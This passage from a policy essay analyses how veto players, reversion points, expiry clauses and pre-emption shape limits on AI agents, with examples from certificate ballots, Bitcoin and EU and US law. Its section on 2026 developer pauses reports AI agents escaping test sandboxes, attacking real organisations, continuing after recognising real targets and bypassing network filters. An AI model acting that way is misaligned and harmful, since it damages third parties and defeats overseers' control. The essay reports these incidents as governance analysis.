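This is only weak evidence of entrenchment. The maintainers added detailed requirements within seven months, compared with 40 years for chemicals. They also had a practical reason to leave authorization optional, since a tool that only reads public weather data may not need it. But the protocol lets a client and a server agree on an older version that both support, so a new requirement does not automatically reach software already in use. Making authorization compulsory would probably have been easier in November 2024,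 when there were hardly any servers to break.

### Changing what happens without agreement

One remedy is to change the reversion point, the outcome that applies if the players fail to agree. Scharpf (1988), in *Decision Rules, Decision Styles, and Policy Choices*, argues that the case for unanimous decisions depends on the reversion point. In a one-off negotiation, failure leaves everyone free to pursue their other options. In a continuing system that nobody can easily leave, failure usually means that the old policy continues, so unanimity protects whoever benefits from that policy, even if the players could not agree to adopt it today.

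The earlier example with four players shows how a different reversion point can change the outcome. The translation service (at 10), the platform (at 30), the developer (at 40) and the government (at 70) could not change a permanent rule at 20.

Now suppose the rule at 20 expires at the end of the year and a strict rule of 80 replaces it unless all four agree on something else. Each player now compares proposals with 80 instead of 20. The translation service, the platform and the developer prefer any rule below 80 to 80 itself, except that the developer is indifferent between 0 and 80. The government's ideal rule is 10 points from 80, so it prefers only rules between 60 and 80. Any rule that all four accept must therefore fall in that range. The translation service still has a veto, but using it would bring in the rule of 80, which it likes least.

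The result again depends on who makes the proposal. The government would propose 70, and any of the others would propose a rule just over 60. Both are inside the core, so either would stay in place if adopted as a permanent rule.

Other reversion points have quite different effects.

| Rule that applies without agreement | Rules all four prefer to it | Result, depending on who proposes |
|---|---|---|
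| 0 | Between 0 and 20 | From 10 to just under 20 |
| 50 | None | 50 |
| 80 | Between 60 and 80 | From just over 60 to 70 |
| 100 | Between 40 and 100 | From just over 40 to 70 |

Under an ordinary expiry clause, as in the first row, a limit disappears unless every veto player agrees to renew it, which strengthens the players who want fewer limits. Making a permissive default easier to reverse requires the permission itself to expire and a stricter rule to replace it. The proposal described earlier for rules enforced in AI chips includes such a stricter baseline.

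The strictest reversion point can produce a looser rule than a milder one would. If the reversion point is a total ban, at 100, the government would accept anything above 40 to avoid it. If the reversion point is 70, the government's ideal, the government would refuse any alternative and the rule would be exactly 70. The threat of a total ban gives the other players more bargaining power because even the government, the strictest player, dislikes it.

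The expiry clause is hard to get adopted. The translation service would veto adding one to the rule at 20, because it can foresee that a rule of at least 60 would replace it. Scharpf similarly objects in a footnote that expiry laws cannot remove the problem because they would harm those who are better off under the existing statute. The clause therefore has to be part of the original permission, or come from someone who does not need the translation service's consent. The insurer, for example, could give its own agent a six-month permission.

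Players may also accept an expiry date more readily when they do not know which side they will be on in the next dispute. In the example of the leaking translation service, the platform would gladly agree to a ban that ended automatically after a month. This is why Dziuda and Loeper favour expiry clauses, which stop an agreement from becoming the status quo in later negotiations. They add that when conditions keep changing back and forth, it may be better to tie the default to those conditions, as some countries tie pensions to inflation or life expectancy. A permission for agents could similarly cover only tasks up to a fixed length, such as half an hour of skilled work. The permission would then not expand as agents improved, provided somebody could measure task length well enough to enforce the limit.

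### Objections to expiry dates

Renewal can become a routine that nobody examines. The British income tax expires every year, and Parliament votes for it again because hardly anyone wants a year without it. Several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 had a four-year limit, but Congress made most of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date guarantees a chance to reconsider a rule, but people can approve the same text again. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that people tend to favor an option because it is already in place, which gives the existing text an advantage. A renewal might work better if the insurer first had to report what its agents had done with the permission.

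Expiry dates also make planning harder. An insurer may not build a translation system if the permission it depends on could end within a year, and a software maker may not build safety tools for a rule that might soon change. Some of this reluctance is useful, because companies that have built less on a permission have less reason to defend it. But the right interval is hard to find, because a permission short enough to keep up with growth in agents' abilities might expire before anyone could recover the cost of a large project. If task length went on doubling every four months, a three-year permission would cover tasks 512 times as long by the time it expired.

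The most serious objection is that deadlines encourage brinkmanship. All four players prefer 65 to 80, but the government may hold out for 70 and the translation service for 61, each hoping the other will give in first. If neither does, the rule becomes 80. Callander and Martin describe standoffs over the US debt ceiling, which recur because Congress raises the ceiling but does not remove it. They also cite Britain's departure from the European Union, which had a two-year deadline with a chaotic exit as the default. Theresa May's opponents in her own party blocked her agreement, and one of them, Boris Johnson, then replaced her as prime minister.

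If the players missed the deadline, a rule of 80 could suddenly stop the insurer's agent from sending most letters to translators, including letters from people waiting for urgent treatment. Players can avoid this by postponing the deadline, as the EU did with some of its duties for AI systems, but then the old permission continues. In the model, the government would refuse to extend the rule at 20 because 80 is much closer to what it wants, but a real government might well agree if thousands of claims were about to stop.

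## Can one layer add a limit when the others will not?

One layer can add a limit alone if everyone it wants to bind has to go through something it controls. Apple did this in 2020 when it set a limit on the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, six months after most of the voting certificate issuers had rejected the same limit. In 2026 AI developers also set limits alone, some within days of learning that their agents had accessed systems they should not have, but each developer's limits mostly applied only to its own work.

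### The votes on certificates

A browser uses a website's TLS certificate to check that it has reached the real site. Companies called issuers confirm who controls a web address and give the site a certificate with an expiry date. Browser makers decide which issuers their software trusts. The two groups write shared rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. A ballot there needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and a majority of the browser makers' votes, so each group is a collective veto player.

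The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), proposed by Ryan Sleevi of Google, would have cut the maximum life of a website certificate from 825 days to 398. Issuers sometimes make mistakes when they check a site, and they could reuse a check for up to 825 days before issuing a certificate that lasted another 825. A mistake could therefore last for about four and a half years, and the ballot would have reduced that to a little over two.

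The browser makers supported the ballot by 7 votes to 0, but the issuers opposed it by 20 to 11, with two abstentions. To pass, the ballot needed 21 of the issuers' 31 votes, so any 11 issuers could have blocked it. Scott Helme, who teaches web security, notes that an earlier attempt at one-year certificates failed in February 2017.

In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) explained why one issuer, Entrust Datacard, voted no. He complained that nobody had provided a comprehensive security analysis, and he cited surveys of website owners. Among customers who answered a survey by the issuer DigiCert, 81 per cent opposed the ballot and 70 per cent replaced their certificates without any automation. They had organised their work around long-lasting certificates, as the insurers in the earlier example had around automatic translation.

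Apple then acted without a ballot. It told a Forum meeting of its plan in February 2020, and on 3 March *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (Wilson, 2020) announced publicly that Apple's devices would require new certificates to last no more than 398 days. The limit covered certificates dated 1 September 2020 or later, so existing ones kept working. An email in the Forum's archive, *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*, adds that Apple could penalise an issuer that broke the rule, or even stop trusting it.

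Other browser makers soon followed. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, wrote in the same discussion that she would have preferred an agreement in the Forum but that "the ball is already rolling". Google adopted Apple's limit in June, according to Chrome Security's *Chrome Browser Update* (2020). In July Mozilla announced in *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) that it intended to adopt the limit even if the Forum voted against it. Mozilla had asked every issuer in its programme about the limit, and all of them already planned to comply by 1 September.

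The CA/Browser Forum wrote the limit into its own rules that month through *Ballot SC031* (2020). It later agreed to reduce the maximum to 47 days in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025).

| Ballot | Proposed maximum | Issuers (yes, no, abstain) | Browser makers (yes, no, abstain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 398 days | 11, 20, 2 | 7, 0, 0 |
| July 2020 | 398 days, with other browser rules | 15, 4, 1 | 5, 0, 1 |
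| April 2025 | 47 days from March 2029 | 25, 0, 5 | 4, 0, 0 |

Seven issuers that had voted no in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted yes in 2020, though they may not have changed their minds about short certificates. A no vote in 2019 kept 825-day certificates in use, but by July 2020 it would only have kept the 825-day limit in the written rules, because Apple and Google were going to reject those certificates anyway. Apple had in effect changed the reversion point, which left the issuers little reason to refuse. The 2020 ballot also covered other requirements, so the votes don't show exactly what issuers thought about certificate lifetimes.

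Apple also proposed the 2025 ballot, and Google, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo endorsed it. It lowers the maximum certificate lifetime to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. At 47 days, a website has to replace its certificate almost eight times a year, which few people with many sites would want to do by hand. Yet no issuer voted no, and Entrust, which had opposed both earlier ballots, abstained. Issuers may have come to agree with the browsers, or automation may have become easier to sell to customers. They may also have concluded from what happened in 2020 that a no vote would achieve little.

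### Why Apple could act alone

A website normally shows the same certificate to every visitor. After September 2020, a new 825-day certificate would have failed on iPhones, while a 398-day certificate worked everywhere. Helme judged that Safari's share of browser use, about 18 per cent, was enough to force the change. A typical site had to either replace its certificate roughly one extra time every two years or lose nearly a fifth of its visitors.

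Site owners also could not avoid Apple by switching suppliers, because their visitors chose the browser. This is probably the most important difference from the insurer's claims agent. If a translation service refused letters that no employee had approved, the insurer could look for a less demanding one.

Apple could shorten the limit on certificate lifetimes by itself, but it could not lengthen it. If it had accepted certificates lasting 1,000 days, sites still could not have used them, because every other browser would have kept rejecting them. The 2020 ballot describes the rule that issuers faced in practice as the union of the browsers' most restrictive policies. This is a deny-overrides rule, though nobody designed it. Certificates therefore belong in the cell of the earlier table where any layer may tighten a rule but all must agree to loosen it.

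Acting alone had drawbacks even in this case. News of the limit first came from a Forum meeting, before Apple had published anything, and one participant in the public discussion had to correct someone who thought existing two-year certificates would stop working on iPhones. Another complained that Apple's email, support page and written policy for issuers did not match. Apple's limit also started five months later than the one in the failed ballot would have, and certificates issued just before it started could last until December 2022.

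Bitcoin has a similar asymmetry. Its users' software checks every new block of transactions against a set of rules and follows the valid chain with the most computing work behind it. If a rule becomes stricter, older software still accepts the new blocks because they also meet the old rule. Miners with most of the computing power can therefore enforce the change by refusing to build on blocks that break it. A looser rule, such as a larger maximum block size, allows blocks that older software rejects, so everyone has to upgrade or the network splits. In August 2017, supporters of larger blocks went ahead without general agreement and ended up with a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash.

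A majority of miners can also impose a narrow rule that other users dislike, such as refusing to process certain people's payments. The asymmetry favours restrictions whether or not they are good ideas.

### What AI developers did alone in 2026

AI developers' pauses in the summer of 2026 followed an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment and escaped through a previously unknown software flaw.

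OpenAI published the news on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day after finding runs in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day, it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations.

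Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but someone had left a connection open by mistake. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. It continued the attack even after identifying the system as real in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal test model broke into a third organisation but stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

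Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the pause lasted several weeks and most of the training had resumed by 31 August, though some high-risk tasks still awaited review. Reuters reported the same day that external cyber evaluations had also resumed.

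OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that right after the Hugging Face incident, the company paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned RL run. OpenAI was responding both to the incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had publicly slowed a model over cyber risks before.

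*OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run on 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

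| Limit | Discovery | Start of limit | Days between | Status on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: all cyber evaluations | 23 July | 23 July | 0 | Resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI: RL training of models for release | 20 July | Probably by 4 August | Up to 15 | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | 20 July | By 18 August | Up to 29 | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: tool use by its most capable models | 20 September | By 25 September | Up to 5 | No announced end |

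OpenAI did not say when the two-week pause began. In the table, the pause is assumed to have ended by 18 August, when OpenAI described it. OpenAI said it would resume training after the September pause only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it does not appear to have announced an end to that pause by 7 October.

Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised. The date of those tests is not public, so how quickly OpenAI acted on them is unknown.

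These limits came quickly because nobody outside the companies had to agree to them. Apple, by comparison, gave issuers 182 days between its public announcement and the start of its limit. A developer can stop its own tests in an afternoon once somebody has read the logs, but the count of days leaves out the time before anyone noticed a problem. Anthropic's earliest incidents date to April, 84 to 113 days before its review began, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

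Both companies used the time to build checks that could detect problems sooner. Anthropic added a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs. OpenAI expanded its monitoring, and its staff should now pause a suspicious run if they cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, though the figure varies widely.

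Anthropic also used its position to set rules for others. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices, such as blocking internet access by default and verifying the block before every test. The testers need Anthropic's models to do this work, so its position resembles Apple's, though only a small group of organisations is affected.

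### Limits that the same company can lift

A developer that can impose a limit without anyone's consent can usually lift it the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves when their safeguards were good enough to resume. They knew the most about their own systems, but they also had a commercial interest in resuming, and their earlier judgements had been unreliable. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. OpenAI had already strengthened its training environments before the intrusion of 20 September, though the intrusion may have involved a different run from the one it restarted in August.

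Written commitments are only somewhat harder to withdraw. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

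Anthropic's stated reason was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if the others carried on without strong protections. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the one that had paused would be less able to do safety research. The argument is plausible, but it is convenient for a company that wants to keep up with its rivals. Almost any developer could use it, and if they all did, none would pause first.

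Five months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its work. This suggests that a company's written promises may be a poor guide to whether it will pause. The summer pauses were much smaller than the pause it had pledged, since they covered only certain tests and training tasks for a few weeks while most of the company's work continued.

A long pause can set a developer back far more than a short one. Suppose that the length of task a rival's models can complete doubles every 4.2 months, the UK AI Security Institute's estimate from the previous section, and that a paused company makes no progress. The length of task the rival's models can complete would grow by about 8 per cent in two weeks and nearly 170 per cent in six months. This overstates the setback from the actual pauses, because the companies went on with other work, but it helps to explain why a developer might accept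 a short pause alone and refuse a long one.

Suppose a developer that adopts a limit first gains b if its rivals follow and loses c if they do not, and it thinks they will follow with probability q. Acting first is worthwhile if qb is greater than (1 − q)c, or equivalently if q is greater than c/(b + c). The developer therefore needs more than a 20 per cent chance that rivals will follow if the possible gain is four times the possible loss, and more than an 80 per cent chance if the loss is four times the gain.

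Apple had little to lose by this measure. Websites and issuers had to replace the certificates, and Safari users would hardly have noticed a limit that nearly every site obeyed. AI developers, however, bear most of the burden of their own limits. OpenAI said its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### Amodei's proposal

In its August post, Anthropic distinguished pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when they conflict, from pacing across the field, which requires companies and governments to coordinate. It said the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate as soon as possible.

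Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): independent evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but it could not take either of the others alone because coordination needs at least one more party.

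The reaction was encouraging for the first step. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the need to pace the field and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI developer, posted "Dario is right", which is not a commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to a delay Meta had chosen for itself.

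Embedded evaluators disrupt development less than a pause does, because it can continue while they work. This probably made it easier for OpenAI to follow. How much they can restrain a company depends on whether they can only report what they find or can also veto decisions, such as resuming a paused training run. A company that gave them a veto could take it back unless a law or a contract with an outside party prevented it.

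Coordinating on pace is harder, even for companies that want to. A company that slows down needs to be able to check whether its rivals have too, and most training happens out of public view. An agreement between competitors to delay their products could also conflict with competition law, which may be why Anthropic asked for a lawful mechanism. Governments would have to settle that legal question. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September covers companies' internal controls and outside audits (see the next section).

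### Which layers could do what Apple did?

For the insurer's claims agent, the layer most like Apple is one that the insurer cannot replace. If a hospital holds the only copy of a claimant's records and refuses requests from agents unless an employee has approved them, the insurer has to comply or do without the records. If a translation service with many competitors set the same limit, it would only lose business. The model's developer is in between, because switching models takes work, but the insurer can do it if the new limit is annoying enough.

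The hospital would also need a way to tell whether a request met its rule. This was fairly easy with certificates, because a browser can calculate how long one lasts from the start and end dates in the file. But according to the 2019 ballot, some issuers had put false start dates on certificates to evade earlier rules. An agent's request might look the same whether or not an employee had read it, so the hospital would have to require proof of approval that the agent could not produce by itself.

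Whether the hospital keeps the rule also depends on who does the extra work. If its staff had to handle every rejected request by telephone, the hospital might drop the rule within a month. If the insurers had to do the work instead, the hospital could keep the rule for years, but it might then have little reason to notice that claimants were waiting longer for treatment.

A layer that controls an unavoidable route has less need for other layers to adopt its limit, but the limit becomes harder to remove when they do. Once Google had copied Apple's rule and the Forum had adopted it, Apple could no longer bring back 825-day certificates by dropping its own rule, because Chrome would still have rejected them. Companies that copy one another's pauses do not get this protection. If OpenAI matches Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, Anthropic can still withdraw its own, and OpenAI controls nothing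 that would stop Anthropic's next training run.

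## What happens to new limits that need several public bodies to agree?

A new limit that needs several public bodies to agree tends to be adopted late and to be hard to correct afterwards. Its strictness depends largely on what happens if the bodies fail to agree. If one of them can act alone, as Apple could with certificates, the others have a reason to reach an agreement. Otherwise, the body most content with the existing rule decides how much it changes.

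### Why governments get stuck with shared decisions

In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) compared West German federalism with the European Community and thought similar institutions were causing similar problems in both. In both, the central government needed the unanimous or nearly unanimous consent of the member governments. In Germany, governments came to decide unanimously even where no formal rule required it.

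Suppose two governments share a rule on claims agents, now set at 20 on the earlier scale from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a complete ban). One government wants 60 and the other wants to keep 20. If they made separate rules, the first could set 60 for its own residents. Under the shared rule its residents stay at 20, so they get less protection than if the two governments had never cooperated. Scharpf calls such systems doubly vulnerable, because the members may fail to reach an effective agreement and may also lose the ability to act separately.

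The governments could switch to majority voting, but the switch normally needs unanimous consent too, and each government would have to give up its veto. It would then sometimes be outvoted, perhaps on a matter it cares about a great deal. In Scharpf's account, the unanimity rule produces poor policies but is still the best available option for each government with the power to change it. Governments do occasionally give up a veto, as they did with the Single European Act in 1987.

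An outdated shared rule also survives because one member still prefers it to the alternatives. That member does not have to defend the rule in public or even show that it still works.

Bargaining takes time and effort, and the amount grows quickly with the number of governments. If the EU's 27 member states negotiated in pairs, they would need 351 sets of talks. Scharpf argued in *The Joint-Decision Trap Revisited* (2006) that the European Commission reduces this work because it alone can propose most EU laws. It can sound out each government separately and draft one text for all of them. This helps them find an agreement they would all accept over the existing rules, but only if one exists. Governments also have to trust that the Commission isn't drafting for one side.

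*Avoiding the 'joint-decision trap'* (Blom-Hansen, 1999) compares Sweden, Norway and Denmark with France and Germany. It argues that joint decision-making causes trouble only when the central government cannot credibly threaten to walk away, and concludes that it becomes an asset when the government can.

In the example of the two governments, suppose the stricter one could leave and set 60 for itself. Insurers in the other country that also serve the stricter country's residents would then have to meet both rules. To avoid this, their government might accept a common rule of 45, although it would never have moved from 20 without the threat. But the threat works only if the stricter government would actually be better off leaving, which the other government can usually judge.

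### The least willing government

Under the political scientist Arild Underdal's law of the least ambitious program, an international agreement can be only as strong as its least enthusiastic member will accept. In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz accept that the law describes many negotiations but show that it depends on assumptions that often fail.

Scharpf observed that unanimity can develop without a rule requiring it. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of international environmental agreements that supports this: 47 per cent of the formal decision rules call for unanimity or consensus, but governments used one or the other in 79 per cent of cases. Majority voting still matters where it exists. EU negotiations over catalytic converters for small cars stalled under unanimity in the late 1980s, and governments agreed on an ambitious standard after the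 rule changed to majority voting.

The law also assumes that each country decides for itself if talks fail. Often an existing joint rule stays in force instead, and the advantage can then shift to the other side. Before the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, any of the five permanent members could have vetoed them. Afterwards, lifting the sanctions required nine of the fifteen votes and no veto, so any permanent member could keep them in place.

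CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, works similarly. It requires a two-thirds majority both to ban all trade in a species and to remove the ban, so if 180 countries vote, 61 can block either change. An international limit on AI agents might likewise be very hard to adopt and then almost as hard to weaken.

A unanimity rule can even protect an ambitious arrangement from the start. At an EU conference in 1996 and 1997, Britain proposed limiting what governments owed people harmed by breaches of European law. Hovi and Sprinz point out that the court's stricter rulings stood because the change required unanimity, and Britain could not get the other governments to agree.

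A reluctant government may also give way under pressure. Britain was the least ambitious member when the EU negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s. The other governments won over Britain's allies with compensation until Britain was the only one still opposed, and it then made concessions. It could have kept refusing, but few governments like to block a deal alone when they will soon need the other members' votes.

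Even the order of voting can affect the outcome. Suppose a limit is set at 20, higher numbers are stricter, and two governments must both agree to change it. One wants 30, the other wants 70, and the two drafts under consideration would set it at 30 or 38. Both governments prefer either draft to the current limit. If they vote on 38 first, the government that wants 30 rejects it, knowing that the other will then accept 30 rather than keep 20. If they vote on 30 first, the government that wants 70 rejects it, knowing that the other will then accept 38. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore move the result by eight points.

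Global rules for AI currently have few of these advantages. Chatham House, a British think tank, warns that the UN's consensus process could reduce AI agreements to the lowest common denominator. It thinks the United States has little incentive to accept international limits on its own industry, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models. It suggests lasting rules may come only after a crisis, when failing to act is clearly worse than coordinating. There is not yet a joint rule on AI agents for a cautious government to defend, so Underdal's law probably applies fairly well.

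### Floors and ceilings

Governments at different levels do not always have to agree on one rule. A higher-level law can set a floor, which lower levels may only make stricter, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed. The American federal minimum wage is a floor, since states can require employers to pay more but cannot allow them to pay less.

In *Asymmetrical Regulation*, the legal scholar William Buzbee (2007) argues that floors and ceilings are less alike than their names suggest. A floor lets states and courts add protection, while a so-called ceiling is often a single federal choice that shuts everyone else out. He thinks this raises the risk of badly fitted rules and of capture by interest groups. In American law, overriding state law in either way is called pre-emption.

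The table shows the rule that would apply in three states that want different levels of strictness, if the federal rule is 40.

| Federal law | State wanting 30 | State wanting 50 | State wanting 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Floor at 40 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Ceiling at 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Both at 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A company that runs one version of its agent nationwide has to meet the strictest rule, which is 70 under the floor and 40 under either form of ceiling. Suppose a fourth state starts to regulate. Under the floor, the company's limit rises if the new state wants more than 70 and otherwise stays the same, so an added government can only tighten the limit. Under either form of ceiling, the company's limit stays at 40 regardless of what the fourth state wants.

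A federal floor lets any state adopt stricter rules within its own borders. A ceiling moves that power to the federal government, where a stricter rule needs the approval of the House, the Senate and usually the President. The number of approvals needed is therefore very different under a floor and a ceiling, even though the number of governments is the same.

The main argument for a ceiling is the cost of complying with many different laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult, and that small companies would suffer most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also cited online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use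 to do it.

That example shows a weakness in the table, which puts every rule on one scale. A company can satisfy rules of 50 and 70 by meeting 70. But if one state requires the insurer to keep a full record of every letter its agent sends and another requires it to delete medical details at once, the insurer can't satisfy both by following the stricter rule. The case for one national rule is much stronger when rules conflict like this than when they differ only in strictness.

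### How states have tightened their rules

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down and to pay for yearly outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which has neither requirement. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it gives legal protection to employees who raise concerns. SB 1047 was outside the winset, the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the existing rules, while the milder bill was within it.

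New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. Each state needed only its own legislature and governor to agree. The later states could also borrow from a law that developers already had to follow, which probably weakened the objection that compliance would be too expensive.

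The federal government could still put pressure on states without a formal vote. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it did not get past the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with almost 70 per cent of the vote, and he plans to introduce the bill again. The White House was not a veto player by the consent test, since Utah's legislators could have passed the bill anyway.

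### Federal pre-emption in late 2026

The ten-year moratorium that the Senate removed from the budget bill in July 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws and put no federal rule in their place. On the scale used here, that is roughly a ceiling at zero. President Trump then pursued part of the same aim without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. In the order, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

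An executive order can direct federal lawyers and attach conditions to some grants, but it does not repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the President nor the Federal Trade Commission can pre-empt state laws on their own authority. In July 2026, the commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

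The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law, and the state loosened it before any court had settled the dispute. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, though the governor had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it in 2024.

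A statute would settle more but needs more agreement. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that pre-empting state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, spent months looking for a Democrat to support pre-emption before he persuaded Lori Trahan. She said the announcement of Claude Mythos's cyber abilities had helped change her mind.

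Their draft, the Great American AI Act, appeared in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it combined federal duties for developers of the most capable models with a three-year limit on state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could override the three states' laws on frontier developers. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year limit. Fiefia, who signed it, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

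In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI. A state could therefore require the insurer to have an employee approve every letter with medical details, but it could not require an audit of the developer whose model wrote the letter.

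The bill would give federal officials 180 days to write several of the detailed rules. If the limit on states took effect first, there could be a period with neither state nor federal rules on those subjects. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but asked Congress not to pre-empt state laws until their federal replacements were ready.

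The November 2026 elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the federal ceiling into a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. She had not yet released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. By early December Congress had still not passed a statute that pre-empted state AI laws in general.

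A new majority doesn't remove the other veto players. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats 56 of 100 senators, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. They also give them about 259 representatives. Overriding a presidential veto with every member voting would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. If Democrats prefer a floor to no law, and no law to a ceiling, while the President has the opposite preferences, neither proposal can pass and states would keep their present powers. The President's position on a floor is an inference from his administration's request for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

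The stalemate may not last, because states keep passing laws that change what companies face if no deal is reached. Like the stricter government in the earlier example, states can act without waiting for the others. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Each new law gives national companies another reason to want a single rule, even a fairly strict one. The chemical industry accepted stronger federal powers in 2016 partly for this reason. But companies may prefer to wait if they expect the courts to strike down the state laws.

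With a floor, courts would also have to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. This is not always obvious, because a state might require faster incident reports but from fewer companies.

### Europe postpones a strict default

The EU's AI Act set strict duties for many high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or set prices for health insurance. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 unless legislators changed the date. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

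The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. The law that postponed these rules also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

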